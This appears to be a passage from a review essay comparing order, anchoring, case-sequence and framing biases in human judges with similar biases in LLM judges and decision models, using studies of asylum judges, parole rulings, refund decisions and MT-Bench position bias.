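Bessis and colleagues suggest instead that models may have learned from ordinary language that later statements often update or conclude earlier ones. If a colleague writes that a meeting is at three and then that it is at four, it makes sense to arrive at four. A reader who applied this habit to the amphetamine case would treat the laboratory report as a correction when it came last. The habit might explain the bias, but it would not make it reasonable, because the laboratory report comes from the better test of the same powder and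 corrects the quick test wherever it appears.

That case had the largest order effect of the six among the human participants, at 0.29 on the 0-to-1 scale. The smallest was 0.00, in a case about a stolen phone. Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that the two parts of the phone case hardly conflict, differing mainly on whether the suspect had an accomplice. Order may matter most when the evidence is directly contradictory, but six cases are too few to establish that.

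The experiment on models also does not separate the effect of order from the effect of distance to the question, because moving evidence to the end of a prompt changes both. Bessis and colleagues propose adding filler text to separate the two, but have not yet done so.

Other work suggests that models are sensitive to order well beyond these cases, but they don't always favour the latest evidence. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) asked LLM judges to approve or block an AI agent's actions, and found that most of the judges changed many decisions when the same evidence came in a different order. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated juries of language models had "sticky early impressions", which is closer to primacy. Studies of people are similarly mixed, so the matched experiment is better evidence about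 these six cases than about models or people in general.

### What an interim verdict changes

Asking for an interim rating adds no evidence, so it should not change the final one. Among the human participants, it moved the final rating further toward the latest evidence. An interim rating lowered the final guilt rating by 0.54 points when the exonerating part came last and raised it by 0.39 when the incriminating part came last.

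GPT-4o showed a different pattern. Giving an interim rating raised its final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 points when the incriminating part came last. GPT-5.2's final rating changed by −0.04 and +0.33 points respectively, somewhere between the two patterns.

The average of these two changes shows whether an interim rating makes the defendant look guiltier overall, and the difference between them shows how much the rating increases the order effect.

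| Who judged | Overall change in guilt | Increase in the order effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | +0.99 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.15 | 0.37 |

The order effect increased for people and for both models, and the differences between the three increases could be due to chance, so the human pattern does reappear in this respect. GPT-4o differs from people in the overall change. Being asked twice moved its judgments against the defendant by about one point out of ten, while people's judgments did not change on average.

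Anchoring doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's results, though Bessis and colleagues mention it as a possibility because the interim rating is an earlier score in the prompt. GPT-4o's final rating rose by 1.27 points when it gave an interim rating after reading the exonerating part. That interim rating was presumably low, so anchoring would have pulled the final rating down and reduced the order effect. The human participants also moved away from their interim ratings, which psychologists call contrast.

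Alternatively, any extra question might have had the same effect on GPT-4o. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this with an interim question unrelated to guilt. Until someone does, it isn't clear that the interim verdict itself caused the extra point. Either way, a developer who adds a preliminary screening step to an LLM judge may get different final verdicts from the same evidence.

### A quantum explanation

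Wojciechowski and colleagues explain the human pattern with the mathematics of quantum theory, but not its physics. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow, and guilt and innocence as two lines at right angles. If the arrow is at an angle θ from the guilty line, the person will judge the defendant innocent with probability sin²θ. Evidence rotates the arrow. When the person gives a verdict, the arrow jumps to the line for that verdict.

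For example, suppose the incriminating part leaves the arrow 20° beyond the guilty line, on the side away from innocence. The exonerating part then rotates it 60° toward innocence. Without an interim verdict, the arrow ends 40° from the guilty line, and the probability of an innocent verdict is sin²40° = 0.41. An interim verdict of guilty would make the exonerating part more powerful by first moving the arrow onto the guilty line. The arrow would then end 60° from that line, and the probability of an innocent verdict would be sin²60° = 0.75.

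But the result depends on where the arrow starts. If the incriminating part had left the arrow 20° short of the guilty line, the probability would be 0.97 without an interim verdict and 0.75 with one. The theory therefore needs further assumptions to predict the human pattern, and it is hard to see how the same mechanism could produce GPT-4o's higher ratings in both orders.

The direct evidence for the theory is also weak. If both biases have a common source, cases with a large order effect should also have a large interim-verdict effect. Across the six cases, Wojciechowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84, which they call preliminary. However, they used the order effect from the trials with an interim rating, and their measure of the interim-verdict effect is equivalent to

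½ × (order effect with an interim rating − order effect without one)

The same quantity appears on both sides of the correlation, so some positive correlation is likely even if the two biases are unrelated. Calculating the order effect from all the trials gave a weaker correlation, which could have been due to chance.

### Which sentencing demand counts more?

The recency effect might not apply to numbers. In German criminal trials, the prosecution demands a sentence before the defence does, and some researchers have worried that this gives the prosecution an unfair advantage by setting the first anchor. If the later demand had more influence, the defence would have the advantage instead.

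In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) tested this with 475 German law students. The students read a detailed file about a man who saw another man kiss his partner and killed him with a bottle. They then read a sentencing demand from each side and chose a prison sentence. The researchers used three pairs of demands and presented each pair in both orders. The table gives the average sentences in months.

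| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order had almost no effect on the sentence, but both demands changed it. Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added about 14 months to the sentence (0.29 per month demanded), and lowering the defence's demand by 48 months removed about 17 or 18 (0.37 per month). These effects are too close for the experiment to show that either side had more influence.

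The average sentence could result from each student averaging the two demands, or from some students following the prosecution and others the defence. Imhoff and Nickolaus favour the second explanation because sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. The standard deviation was 14 to 21 months when the demands differed by 30 months, and 28 to 31 months when they differed by 126. But students may also accept a wider range of sentences when the demands are far apart, which would increase the variation even if no student followed one side.

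The students could turn back to the earlier demand, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this as realistic, since German judges take notes and have both figures in front of them when they decide. Being able to turn back probably doesn't fully explain the difference from the Polish experiment, where most participants could do so too. A simpler possibility is that two numbers are easier to weigh against each other than two conflicting accounts of a crime. However, the participants were students rather than judges, and a party's demand is legitimate information, so the experiment is better evidence about order than about whether the demands biased anyone.

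### Two answers side by side

An LLM judge that compares two answers receives all the evidence in one prompt, but one answer still has to come first. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, even after researchers swap the two, it is choosing by position.

Researchers established position bias as a standard weakness of LLM judges in 2023 and 2024. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts, depending on the model, though those figures include some noise. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

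The newest LLM judges are generally much less affected by the order of the answers in pairwise comparisons. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. Typed decision models have not improved in the same way. All eight they tested had a position bias, and the worst changed 24 in 100 verdicts beyond chance.

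Norman and colleagues also found little bias in most of the newer models. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's choices deviated from an even split between positions by only 0.4 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's deviated by 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2's by 9.4. Before testing the newest models, the researchers predicted that three models designed to reason before answering would all deviate by less than 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. A developer also can't infer a model's bias from its brand, since Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated by 0.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5.

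A judge can be swayed by position and still show a low deviation. One that always chose the first of two poems and the second of two computer programs would look perfectly balanced on an equal mix of both. A similar but partial cancellation appears in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on pairs of summaries. When each pair was shown in both orders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose whichever summary came first for 38 pairs and whichever came second for 68. Its overall preference for the second position was slight, although position had decided the verdict in all 106 pairs.

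The task can change the size and direction of a model's position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, however, it favoured the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A general tendency to give more weight to whatever comes last would explain the results for the summaries but not for those questions. Position bias therefore seems to be a different problem from the recency effect that GPT-4o shared with the Polish judges.

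## Earlier cases and their effect on the next verdict

Judges usually decide several cases in a row. A trial judge may rule on a string of motions in a morning, and a developer may give an LLM judge fifty items in a single conversation. The earlier cases can make the next verdict more like the earlier verdicts (assimilation) or less like them (contrast). If the cases are unrelated and come in random order, both effects are biases, because the right verdict on one case doesn't depend on the cases before it.

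### Asylum judges after a grant

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 US immigration judges, who granted asylum in 29% of the cases. Each court assigns cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they arrive, so a strong claim should not make the next claim weaker. If anything, similar claims arrive together, for instance when a war breaks out, which would make consecutive decisions agree.

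Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous case than after denying it. That is a tiny effect, but many judges grant or deny almost every application from certain countries, so the previous case could rarely change the outcome. Without those extreme records, the effect was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.3 points when the two cases also fell on the same day and were of the same type (either both applicants had come forward themselves or the government had brought both to court). After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials.

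Chen and colleagues convert these effects into a share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the bias:

share reversed = 2 × b × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the usual grant rate and b is how much lower that rate is after a grant than after a denial. The formula works because the rate falls by b × (1 − a) after a grant, which happens a fraction a of the time, and rises by b × a after a denial, which happens the rest of the time. With b = 0.033 and a grant rate of about 40%, the formula gives 1.6% of decisions, the figure the paper reports for the narrow sample. For the full sample, it gives about 0.2%, or roughly 300 of the 150,357 decisions.

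Nobody knows which of the asylum decisions were correct, so Chen and colleagues also studied an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed real loan applications, six at a time. The officers knew that the order was random, and the researchers knew which loans had performed well. When the officers' pay did not reward accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. The effect was similar after the researchers corrected for the true quality of the loans, so the officers were making mistakes. Paying them for accuracy made the effect much smaller. Baseball umpires were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one, even for pitches in the same place.

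Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. This is the belief that a random streak is due to end. Someone who has seen a coin land heads three times may expect tails, though the chance is still one half. Similarly, a judge who has just granted two applications may expect the third to be weak before opening the file.

Contrast could produce the same decisions, because an ordinary claim may look weaker to a judge who has just heard a very strong one. Contrast should depend on how strong the previous case was, whereas the gambler's fallacy depends only on how it was decided. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of the previous case made no difference once they accounted for the decision. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but they measured strength imperfectly and don't rule out contrast.

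A private quota is a less likely explanation. A judge trying to limit the number of grants would respond to how many were made recently, not to their order. But judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials, while a grant followed by a denial made no clear difference compared with two denials.

### The parole judges and their critics

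The Israeli parole study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), reported a far larger effect of case order. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, spending roughly six minutes on each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

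Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. If so, only the number of earlier cases matters, not how the judge decided them. As evidence, they report that a case's position in the session predicted the ruling even after they controlled for elapsed time, while elapsed time did not improve the prediction once they controlled for position. But position and time are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

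The rulings also show no sign of the gambler's fallacy, since judges who had granted a larger share of the day's earlier requests were more likely to grant the next one. This may not be assimilation, because strong cases might have clustered on certain days.

Critics doubt that the order of cases was random, because prisoners with lawyers tended to be heard early. Danziger and colleagues argue that the order almost always depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that the lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the proceedings. But a lawyer's arrival can't determine when a prisoner without a lawyer is heard. The original analysis controlled for the offence, previous imprisonment, time served and access to a rehabilitation programme, but not for legal representation.

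A second objection is that the order of cases may depend on how long the judge expects them to take. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and puts off any case that looks likely to take longer. The last rulings before lunch will then be mostly refusals, even if the judge would have decided every case the same way at any time of day. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the true effect is smaller than it looks. *The Myth of the Hungry Judge*, an article by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, argues that scheduling alone could produce the dramatic pattern in the data.

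This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared before them, which would make it hard to put off the long ones. Mind Hacks' *Rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) concludes that the simulation shows a rational judge could have produced the famous graph, but doesn't settle the matter.

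The size of the effect has also made people suspicious. In Nautilus' *Impossibly hungry judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that it is too large for any psychological mechanism to explain. If hunger affected decisions this much, it would disrupt every workplace shortly before lunch. This is a good reason to reject the drop from 65% to nearly zero as a measure of tiredness, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Economists who later used a similar pattern to study reoffending found a weaker decline between breaks.

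The study influences debates about AI because legal writers often cite it when comparing automated decisions with human ones. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that an effect of doubtful validity is a poor argument for using AI in law. The asylum and loan studies are much better evidence for a comparison with LLM judges, even though their effects are smaller.

### A history of yes or no

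Earlier items can affect the judgments of language models too. In 2024, Nuo Chen and colleagues asked models to grade batches of documents for their relevance to a search. The models gave lower grades to documents that came after highly relevant ones. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues describe this effect, known as threshold priming, as a form of contrast. The highly relevant documents seem to have raised the standard for the next ones.

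In 2026, Temkit's *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments") tested the effect of earlier verdicts on a much larger scale, with 84,088 calls to 12 models. The models answered yes/no questions about 63 items, such as whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item ten times with no history and ten times after each of several conversation histories. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier evaluations, all of them accurate. Some histories were 90% "yes", some 90% "no", and some evenly balanced.

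The bias score measures how far a history moves the verdicts toward its own majority:

bias score = P(v | history) − P(v | no history)

Here v is the more common verdict in the history. Suppose a model approves a comment in five of ten tries without a history and in six of ten after a history of mostly "yes". The score is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, or ten points toward the history. If the model also approves it in six of ten tries after a history of mostly "no", the share of "no" falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

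The average score was +0.053 after histories of mostly "yes", a shift of about five points toward the history, and −0.113 after histories of mostly "no". Temkit interprets the negative score as an eleven-point shift toward "no" and concludes that models generally follow the history, and follow a negative one more strongly. Across all histories, including the balanced ones, the average was −0.054, with a Cohen's d of −0.17.

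But by the formula, a score of −0.113 after a "no" history is a shift away from "no", and some of the detailed results support that reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five comments in all ten tries without a history and accepted all five in every try after a history of mostly "no", so each of these comments has a score of −1. The token probabilities for the code questions look similar. Without a history, the probability of "yes" was 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B. Both kinds of history raised that probability in both models, so a run of rejections made these two models more willing to approve code.

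The direction of the effect is therefore clear only for the "yes" histories, where both readings give a five-point shift toward "yes". An early version of *AMEL* described the whole effect as assimilation. The later version separates items by whether their right answer matches the history, and reports that the models resisted the history on items where it doesn't match. After twenty pieces of bad code, a mediocre piece may look good, which would be threshold priming in reverse.

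Two other results don't depend on the direction. The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history. That figure includes some noise, but not much, because each majority came from ten tries and the models usually gave the same answer when asked again. The history also had a larger effect on borderline cases. The size of d was 0.36 for items on which the model's own answers were most divided, compared with 0.15 for items it had answered the same way every time.

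The average score was practically the same after 5 turns of history as after 50, although Llama 3.2 3B's token probabilities continued to change. On code questions, five rejections had about the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, came at the end, or were spread through it. GPT-4o, by contrast, showed a recency effect within a single case. The results do not support the idea that LLM judges tire as the parole judges supposedly did. The experiment had no histories of one to four turns, so it cannot show how quickly the effect sets in.

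Most of the effect seems to come from having judged earlier items rather than from long conversations in general. When Temkit replaced a balanced history with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, GPT-4.1 Nano's average score on code moved by 5 points instead of 30, and Llama 3.2 3B's moved by 18 instead of 45.

The overall effect is d = −0.17, but its size is uncertain because about 7% of the responses were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no". Most of these came from two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to answer that it depends. If all the unclear responses were counted in the direction that most shrinks the effect, d would be −0.025, which is close to zero. If they were all counted in the other direction, it would be −0.32, though neither extreme is likely.

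### Past cases from a database

A history contains both the earlier cases and the verdicts on them, so either could have affected the next verdict. Yao and colleagues separated the two in a common design for handling refunds and claims, in which a program looks up similar past cases and shows them to a model along with the written policy and the new request. The model reads the facts of each past case and the recorded decision, and the researchers could change either one.

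Their main experiment used nine public policies, including Apple's warranty, eBay's money-back guarantee and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. One of the researchers wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls. They kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved at least once and denied at least once in four tries.

One request came from a customer of Steam, an online shop for computer games. Steam guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for less than 2 hours, and reviews other requests at its discretion. This customer had bought a game 9 days earlier and played it for 3 hours, and complained that an update had removed the advertised co-operative mode. The three past cases were near-copies of this request, and all three deserved a denial. In one the customer had played for 120 hours, in another the customer was banned from the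 game, and in the third the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which Steam's policy excludes.

DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when those three cases were recorded as denials, and in all six when the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to APPROVE. One of its written reasons acknowledged the cue by citing "similar past cases", whereas the justifications in *The Silent Judge* never mentioned the labels that had shifted the verdicts.

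For each request, the researchers also wrote three near-copies that deserved approval. In the Steam case, the customers in these near-copies had played for 40 to 90 minutes. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for all 65 requests. The rate was 55.1% without any past cases.

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
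| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of about 42. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rate by an average of 33 points on the same requests. On a second set of requests, under the policies of invented organisations, it raised the rate by 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

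The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases came without decisions, the approval rate was 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21 points. Most of the difference came from the approvable cases lowering the rate, since the deniable ones changed it little compared with a search that found nothing.

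With the two effects combined, three past cases that deserved approval and had received it reduced DeepSeek's approval rate from 55% to 44%. The highest rate in the table, 73.6%, came from a database in which all three decisions were wrong.

### Is it a mistake to follow past cases?

Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and a refund desk with some discretion can reasonably consider its past decisions. A recorded decision about a near-copy may therefore be relevant to the next verdict. Another experiment by Yao and colleagues supports this charitable reading of DeepSeek's behavior. They gave DeepSeek past cases that were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, compared with 43 points in the same run when the past cases were near-copies of the request being judged. If DeepSeek had merely repeated the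 word it saw most often, the resemblance should have mattered much less.

Even so, the prompt told the model to apply the written criteria to the facts. A recorded approval for a customer who had played for 120 hours isn't a good reason to approve one who has played for 3. A careful official would notice that the earlier decision was hard to explain under the rules and give it little weight. DeepSeek followed recorded decisions at least as much when they were wrongly favourable as when they were correct. One remedy is to have a model check each recorded decision before the judge sees it, but this creates other problems.

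The effect of the facts has two plausible explanations. DeepSeek may have used the approvable cases to work out what the new request lacked, since 3 hours of play stands out beside three customers who played for less than 2. This could be sensible reasoning if the missing feature matters under the policy. Alternatively, the good cases may have raised DeepSeek's standard for approval, as in threshold priming.

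To test whether the past cases had moved DeepSeek toward the right answer, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests without seeing any past cases. The three agreed to approve 19 requests and deny 20, and found one impossible to decide from the facts. If the approvable cases exposed real weaknesses, they should have lowered approval mainly for the 20 requests that people would deny. But approval fell by 24.6 points for the requests that people would approve and by 23.3 points for the others. The past cases therefore moved DeepSeek away from the human answer on the requests that people would approve.

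With only 39 requests, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −25 to +24 points, so the effect could be much stronger in one group than in the other. The result shows that the effect isn't purely a correction, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek ignored what mattered.

Past cases about a different request still had most of this effect. DeepSeek's approval rate was 22 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, compared with 29 points lower when the cases were near-copies of the request itself. For 52 of the 65 requests, the approvable cases from the other request relied on the same rules as the request's own near-copies, so they too could have shown DeepSeek what was missing. The 22-point difference is therefore not clear evidence of a raised bar.

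### Toward earlier verdicts, or away from them?

The asylum judges moved away from their last decision, while the three models that Yao and colleagues tested moved toward the decisions they read. This may not be the same bias in reverse, because the judges had made the earlier decisions themselves, about unrelated people, whereas the models read someone else's decisions about cases almost identical to the new one.

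Another of their experiments more closely resembles the asylum courts. DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases in the same conversation, either all approvable or all deniable, and then received a borderline request under the same policy. It was 9.4 points less likely to approve the request after three approvals than after three denials. This effect is in the same direction as the asylum judges' and close in size to the loan officers' 8 points. However, there were only 32 requests, and the interval runs from −26.8 to +5.4, so the result could easily be due to chance.

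In the experiments with past cases, a correctly approved case had two effects on the next verdict. Its decision pulled the verdict toward approval, and its facts pushed it toward denial. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, the pull was stronger than the push. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after correct approvals and 28.7% after correct denials, a difference of +15 points. When the past cases were about a different request, the pull was only 9 points, and the published figures imply a push of about 16 points when the cases carried decisions. The net effect would be about −7 points. This is a rough calculation with no uncertainty interval, but it suggests that a model may follow earlier verdicts when the cases are nearly identical and move away from them when the cases are only related.

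So the overall effect of earlier cases may sometimes run in the same direction for judges and the model, but the separate effects of decisions and facts differ. The asylum judges reacted against the previous decision, and the strength of the previous case had no detectable effect once Chen and colleagues accounted for that decision. DeepSeek's verdicts shifted toward earlier decisions, while the facts of earlier cases shifted them in the opposite direction. A gambler's fallacy can't explain the shift toward earlier decisions, because it would make a recorded approval lower the chance of another. The effect of the facts is closer to the contrast effects that people show elsewhere. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, speed daters were more likely to reject someone if the previous person had been very attractive.

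Similarity between cases also affects human judges and DeepSeek differently. The drop in judges' approval rate after a grant was 4.2 points larger when two successive asylum applicants had the same nationality. DeepSeek leaned more toward the earlier decision when the cases were more similar. The comparison is loose, because two applicants from the same country may have little else in common, while the near-copies shown to DeepSeek differed from the request in only one to five details.

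Earlier cases affect both people and models more when the call is close. The effect on umpires more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, and judges with moderate grant rates reacted more than those who almost always ruled the same way. When Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek past cases about a different request, changing the recorded decisions had no visible effect on requests the model always denied, but moved approval by about 13 points on requests where its decisions varied. This similarity is weak evidence of a common cause, because almost any influence will change more verdicts when the case is already close to the line.

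A fair test of the gambler's fallacy in a model would need unrelated cases in random order, with the model's own verdicts left in the conversation. Temkit came close by having three small models judge 21 items in a row. In one arrangement, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%, but the good items came first and the bad ones last, so the models might have given the same answers if they had judged each item separately. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the cases fixed and changing only the earlier verdicts, which they cannot do with a human judge who remembers deciding them.

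## Framing: the same facts in other words

A judge can also react to how a case is worded, even when the facts stay the same. Strictly defined, a framing effect is a difference between decisions on two logically equivalent descriptions, such as "75% lean" and "25% fat". *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) cites an experiment in which people said food tasted better when they had read the "lean" description.

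An anchor or a past case might tell the judge something useful, so being influenced by it isn't necessarily a bias. This objection mostly doesn't apply to framing, because the descriptions being compared state the same facts. But a speaker's choice of words can still be a hint. A doctor who mentions the 90% of patients who survive an operation, rather than the 10% who die, may be recommending it.

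Other changes of wording look like framing but alter more than the description. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of someone who wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed. A model has to classify the problem, and the plain way to ask is "Is this a courts question?" "This is not a courts question, correct?" is a leading question because it shows which answer the speaker expects. Mentioning the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop before asking whether this is a consumer question adds information, or at least draws attention to one fact. "I'm desperate, please tell me if this is a courts question" puts emotional pressure on the model but changes nothing about the claim.

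Kim and colleagues also treat emotional tone as a separate problem, but they count leading questions and added premises as framing. The narrower definition is more useful for finding bias, because a judge may have a good reason to respond to a premise or to another person's opinion.

### The settlement and the vaccine

The magistrate judges whom Guthrie and colleagues tested in 2001 also considered a copyright case on the eve of trial. The plaintiff was claiming $200,000 and had a 50% chance of winning, and each side would spend about $50,000 on lawyers if the case went ahead. Half the judges said whether the plaintiff should accept an offer of $60,000. The others said whether the defendant should agree to pay $140,000. Both offers were $10,000 better than the average result of a trial:

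plaintiff's average gain = 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000

defendant's average loss = 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000

Rachlinski and Wistrich report that 40% of the judges thought the plaintiff should settle and 25% thought the defendant should. The judges had no money at stake, but they were more willing to gamble on behalf of the defendant, who faced a loss.

The plaintiff and the defendant are different people in mirror-image positions, so this isn't framing in the strict sense. Kahneman and Tversky's classic test comes much closer. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Faced with this choice, 72% of people chose the certain option. When another group read about the same programmes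 in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

*Decision making in civil disputes* (2008) illustrates the usual explanation with a curve for the value that people place on lives saved and lost. The curve flattens as the numbers grow, so saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for deaths:

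| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Counting lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Counting deaths | −√400 = −20.0 | −⅔ × √600 = −16.3 |

The certain option is better for someone who counts lives saved, and the gamble is better for someone who counts deaths.

Rachlinski and Wistrich gave judges two versions of this problem. In one, federal judges considered whether a drug company had chosen appropriately between two vaccines. When the materials described the outcomes in lives saved, 91% approved of the certain option, compared with 74% when they described them in deaths. In the other, bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for paying a firm's creditors. When the materials described the debt as paid, 92% chose the certain plan, compared with 73% when they described it as unpaid.

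### Are judges less affected than other people?

The judges' preference for the certain option fell by about 17 points in the vaccine case and 18.5 in the bankruptcy case, compared with 50 points in the classic experiment. However, percentages exaggerate the contrast, because nearly all the judges preferred the certain option at first, and the same change in odds produces a smaller change in a share close to 100%. The odds of choosing the certain option fell by a factor of about 9 among the people in the classic experiment and about 4 in both groups of judges.

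The problems also differed. The federal judges were reviewing a choice that a company had already made, which may have encouraged them to defer to it, and no lay group answered the same questions. For the settlement problem, Rachlinski and Wistrich likewise report a smaller effect in judges than in other people who considered similar problems. *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement* provides a more direct comparison, though of lawyers rather than judges. Both lawyers and other professionals were much more likely to settle a claim when it looked like a gain, though there was some evidence that the lawyers were less affected. Legal experience may therefore weaken the effect, but it doesn't remove it.

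Even the closest rewordings can be read as stating different facts. "$200,000 of the debt will be paid for sure" could mean that at least $200,000 will be paid, and "$400,000 will remain unpaid" could mean that at least $400,000 will remain unpaid. A judge who read them that way would have good reason to like the certain plan less in the second wording. Rachlinski and Wistrich can't rule this out, but they find framing a more plausible explanation because similar effects appear in so many other settings.

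### Losses and missed gains

The same article reports six more experiments, which compare someone who suffers a loss with someone who misses a gain. In four of them, judges gave a yes/no ruling. The last two columns show how many judges ruled for the person who missed the gain and how many ruled for the person who suffered the loss.

| Missed gain | Loss | Rulings after a missed gain | Rulings after a loss |
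|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant gets a 5% raise during 12% inflation | A consultant gets a 7% pay cut with no inflation | 0% | 45% |
| A seller lets a $38,000 video game go for $1 | A buyer pays $38,000 for a $1 video game | 41% | 82% |
| A college doesn't hire a man of 61 | A college dismisses a man of 61 | 14% | 30% |
| An agency cancels a developer's option to buy water rights | An agency cancels water rights that a developer owns | 13% | 24% |

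The differences are all in the same direction. In the pay dispute, the raise left the consultant with 1.05 / 1.12 = 94% of his old buying power, and the cut left him with 93%. That one-point gap can hardly explain why nine of 20 judges ruled for him after the cut and none of 20 after the raise.

In the other two experiments, participants set damages. The median award was $2.5 million when a hospital's negligence had blinded a man, and $1.5 million when it had deprived him of an operation that would have restored his sight.

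None of these pairs is logically equivalent. Someone who loses a job may have taken on a mortgage that depends on it, whereas an applicant probably hasn't. But the judges in the age case only had to decide whether the college had acted because of the man's age, and the evidence on that was the same in both versions, so the difference was real but irrelevant to their decision. The video game case is less clear, because a seller who prices a $1 game at $38,000 may look dishonest, and a judge could reasonably consider that.

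### The same problem for a typed decision model

Imperatrice and colleagues gave the framing test to Jev, the typed decision model from the dice experiment. They used the classic problem and a reworded scenario, each with a gain version and a loss version, and collected 2,000 responses. Jev had to choose an option itself rather than assess someone else's choice.

The bias almost disappears if only Jev's answers are counted. In the classic problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses about gains and 97% of responses about losses. All 15 exceptions occurred when the risky option was listed first. In the reworded scenario, Jev chose the certain option every time.

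The probabilities behind those answers moved much more. For a choice between two options, Jev's confidence equals twice the probability of the preferred option, minus one. A confidence of 90% therefore means a probability of 95%. Working backwards from the confidence figures gives these approximate probabilities for the risky option:

| Scenario | Gain wording | Loss wording | Reported change (percentage points) |
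|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 5% | 40% | +34 |
| Reworded | 31% | 21% | −11 |

In the classic problem, the loss wording made the gamble more attractive to Jev, as it does to people. In the reworded scenario, it made the gamble less attractive. The results may differ because the classic problem appears in many textbooks and articles, from which Jev could have learned how people answer it. The experiment didn't test that, and two scenarios are too few to show which result is typical.

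It is also unclear which of Jev's outputs to compare with the human results. Its answers shifted by 3 points, far less than the judges' did. Its probabilities in the classic problem shifted by 34 points, about twice the share of judges who changed sides, but one model giving an option a 40% probability isn't equivalent to 40% of judges choosing it.

The probabilities matter because software often acts on them. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. If the probability falls from 83% to 77%, the request goes to a person even though the model's preferred answer hasn't changed.

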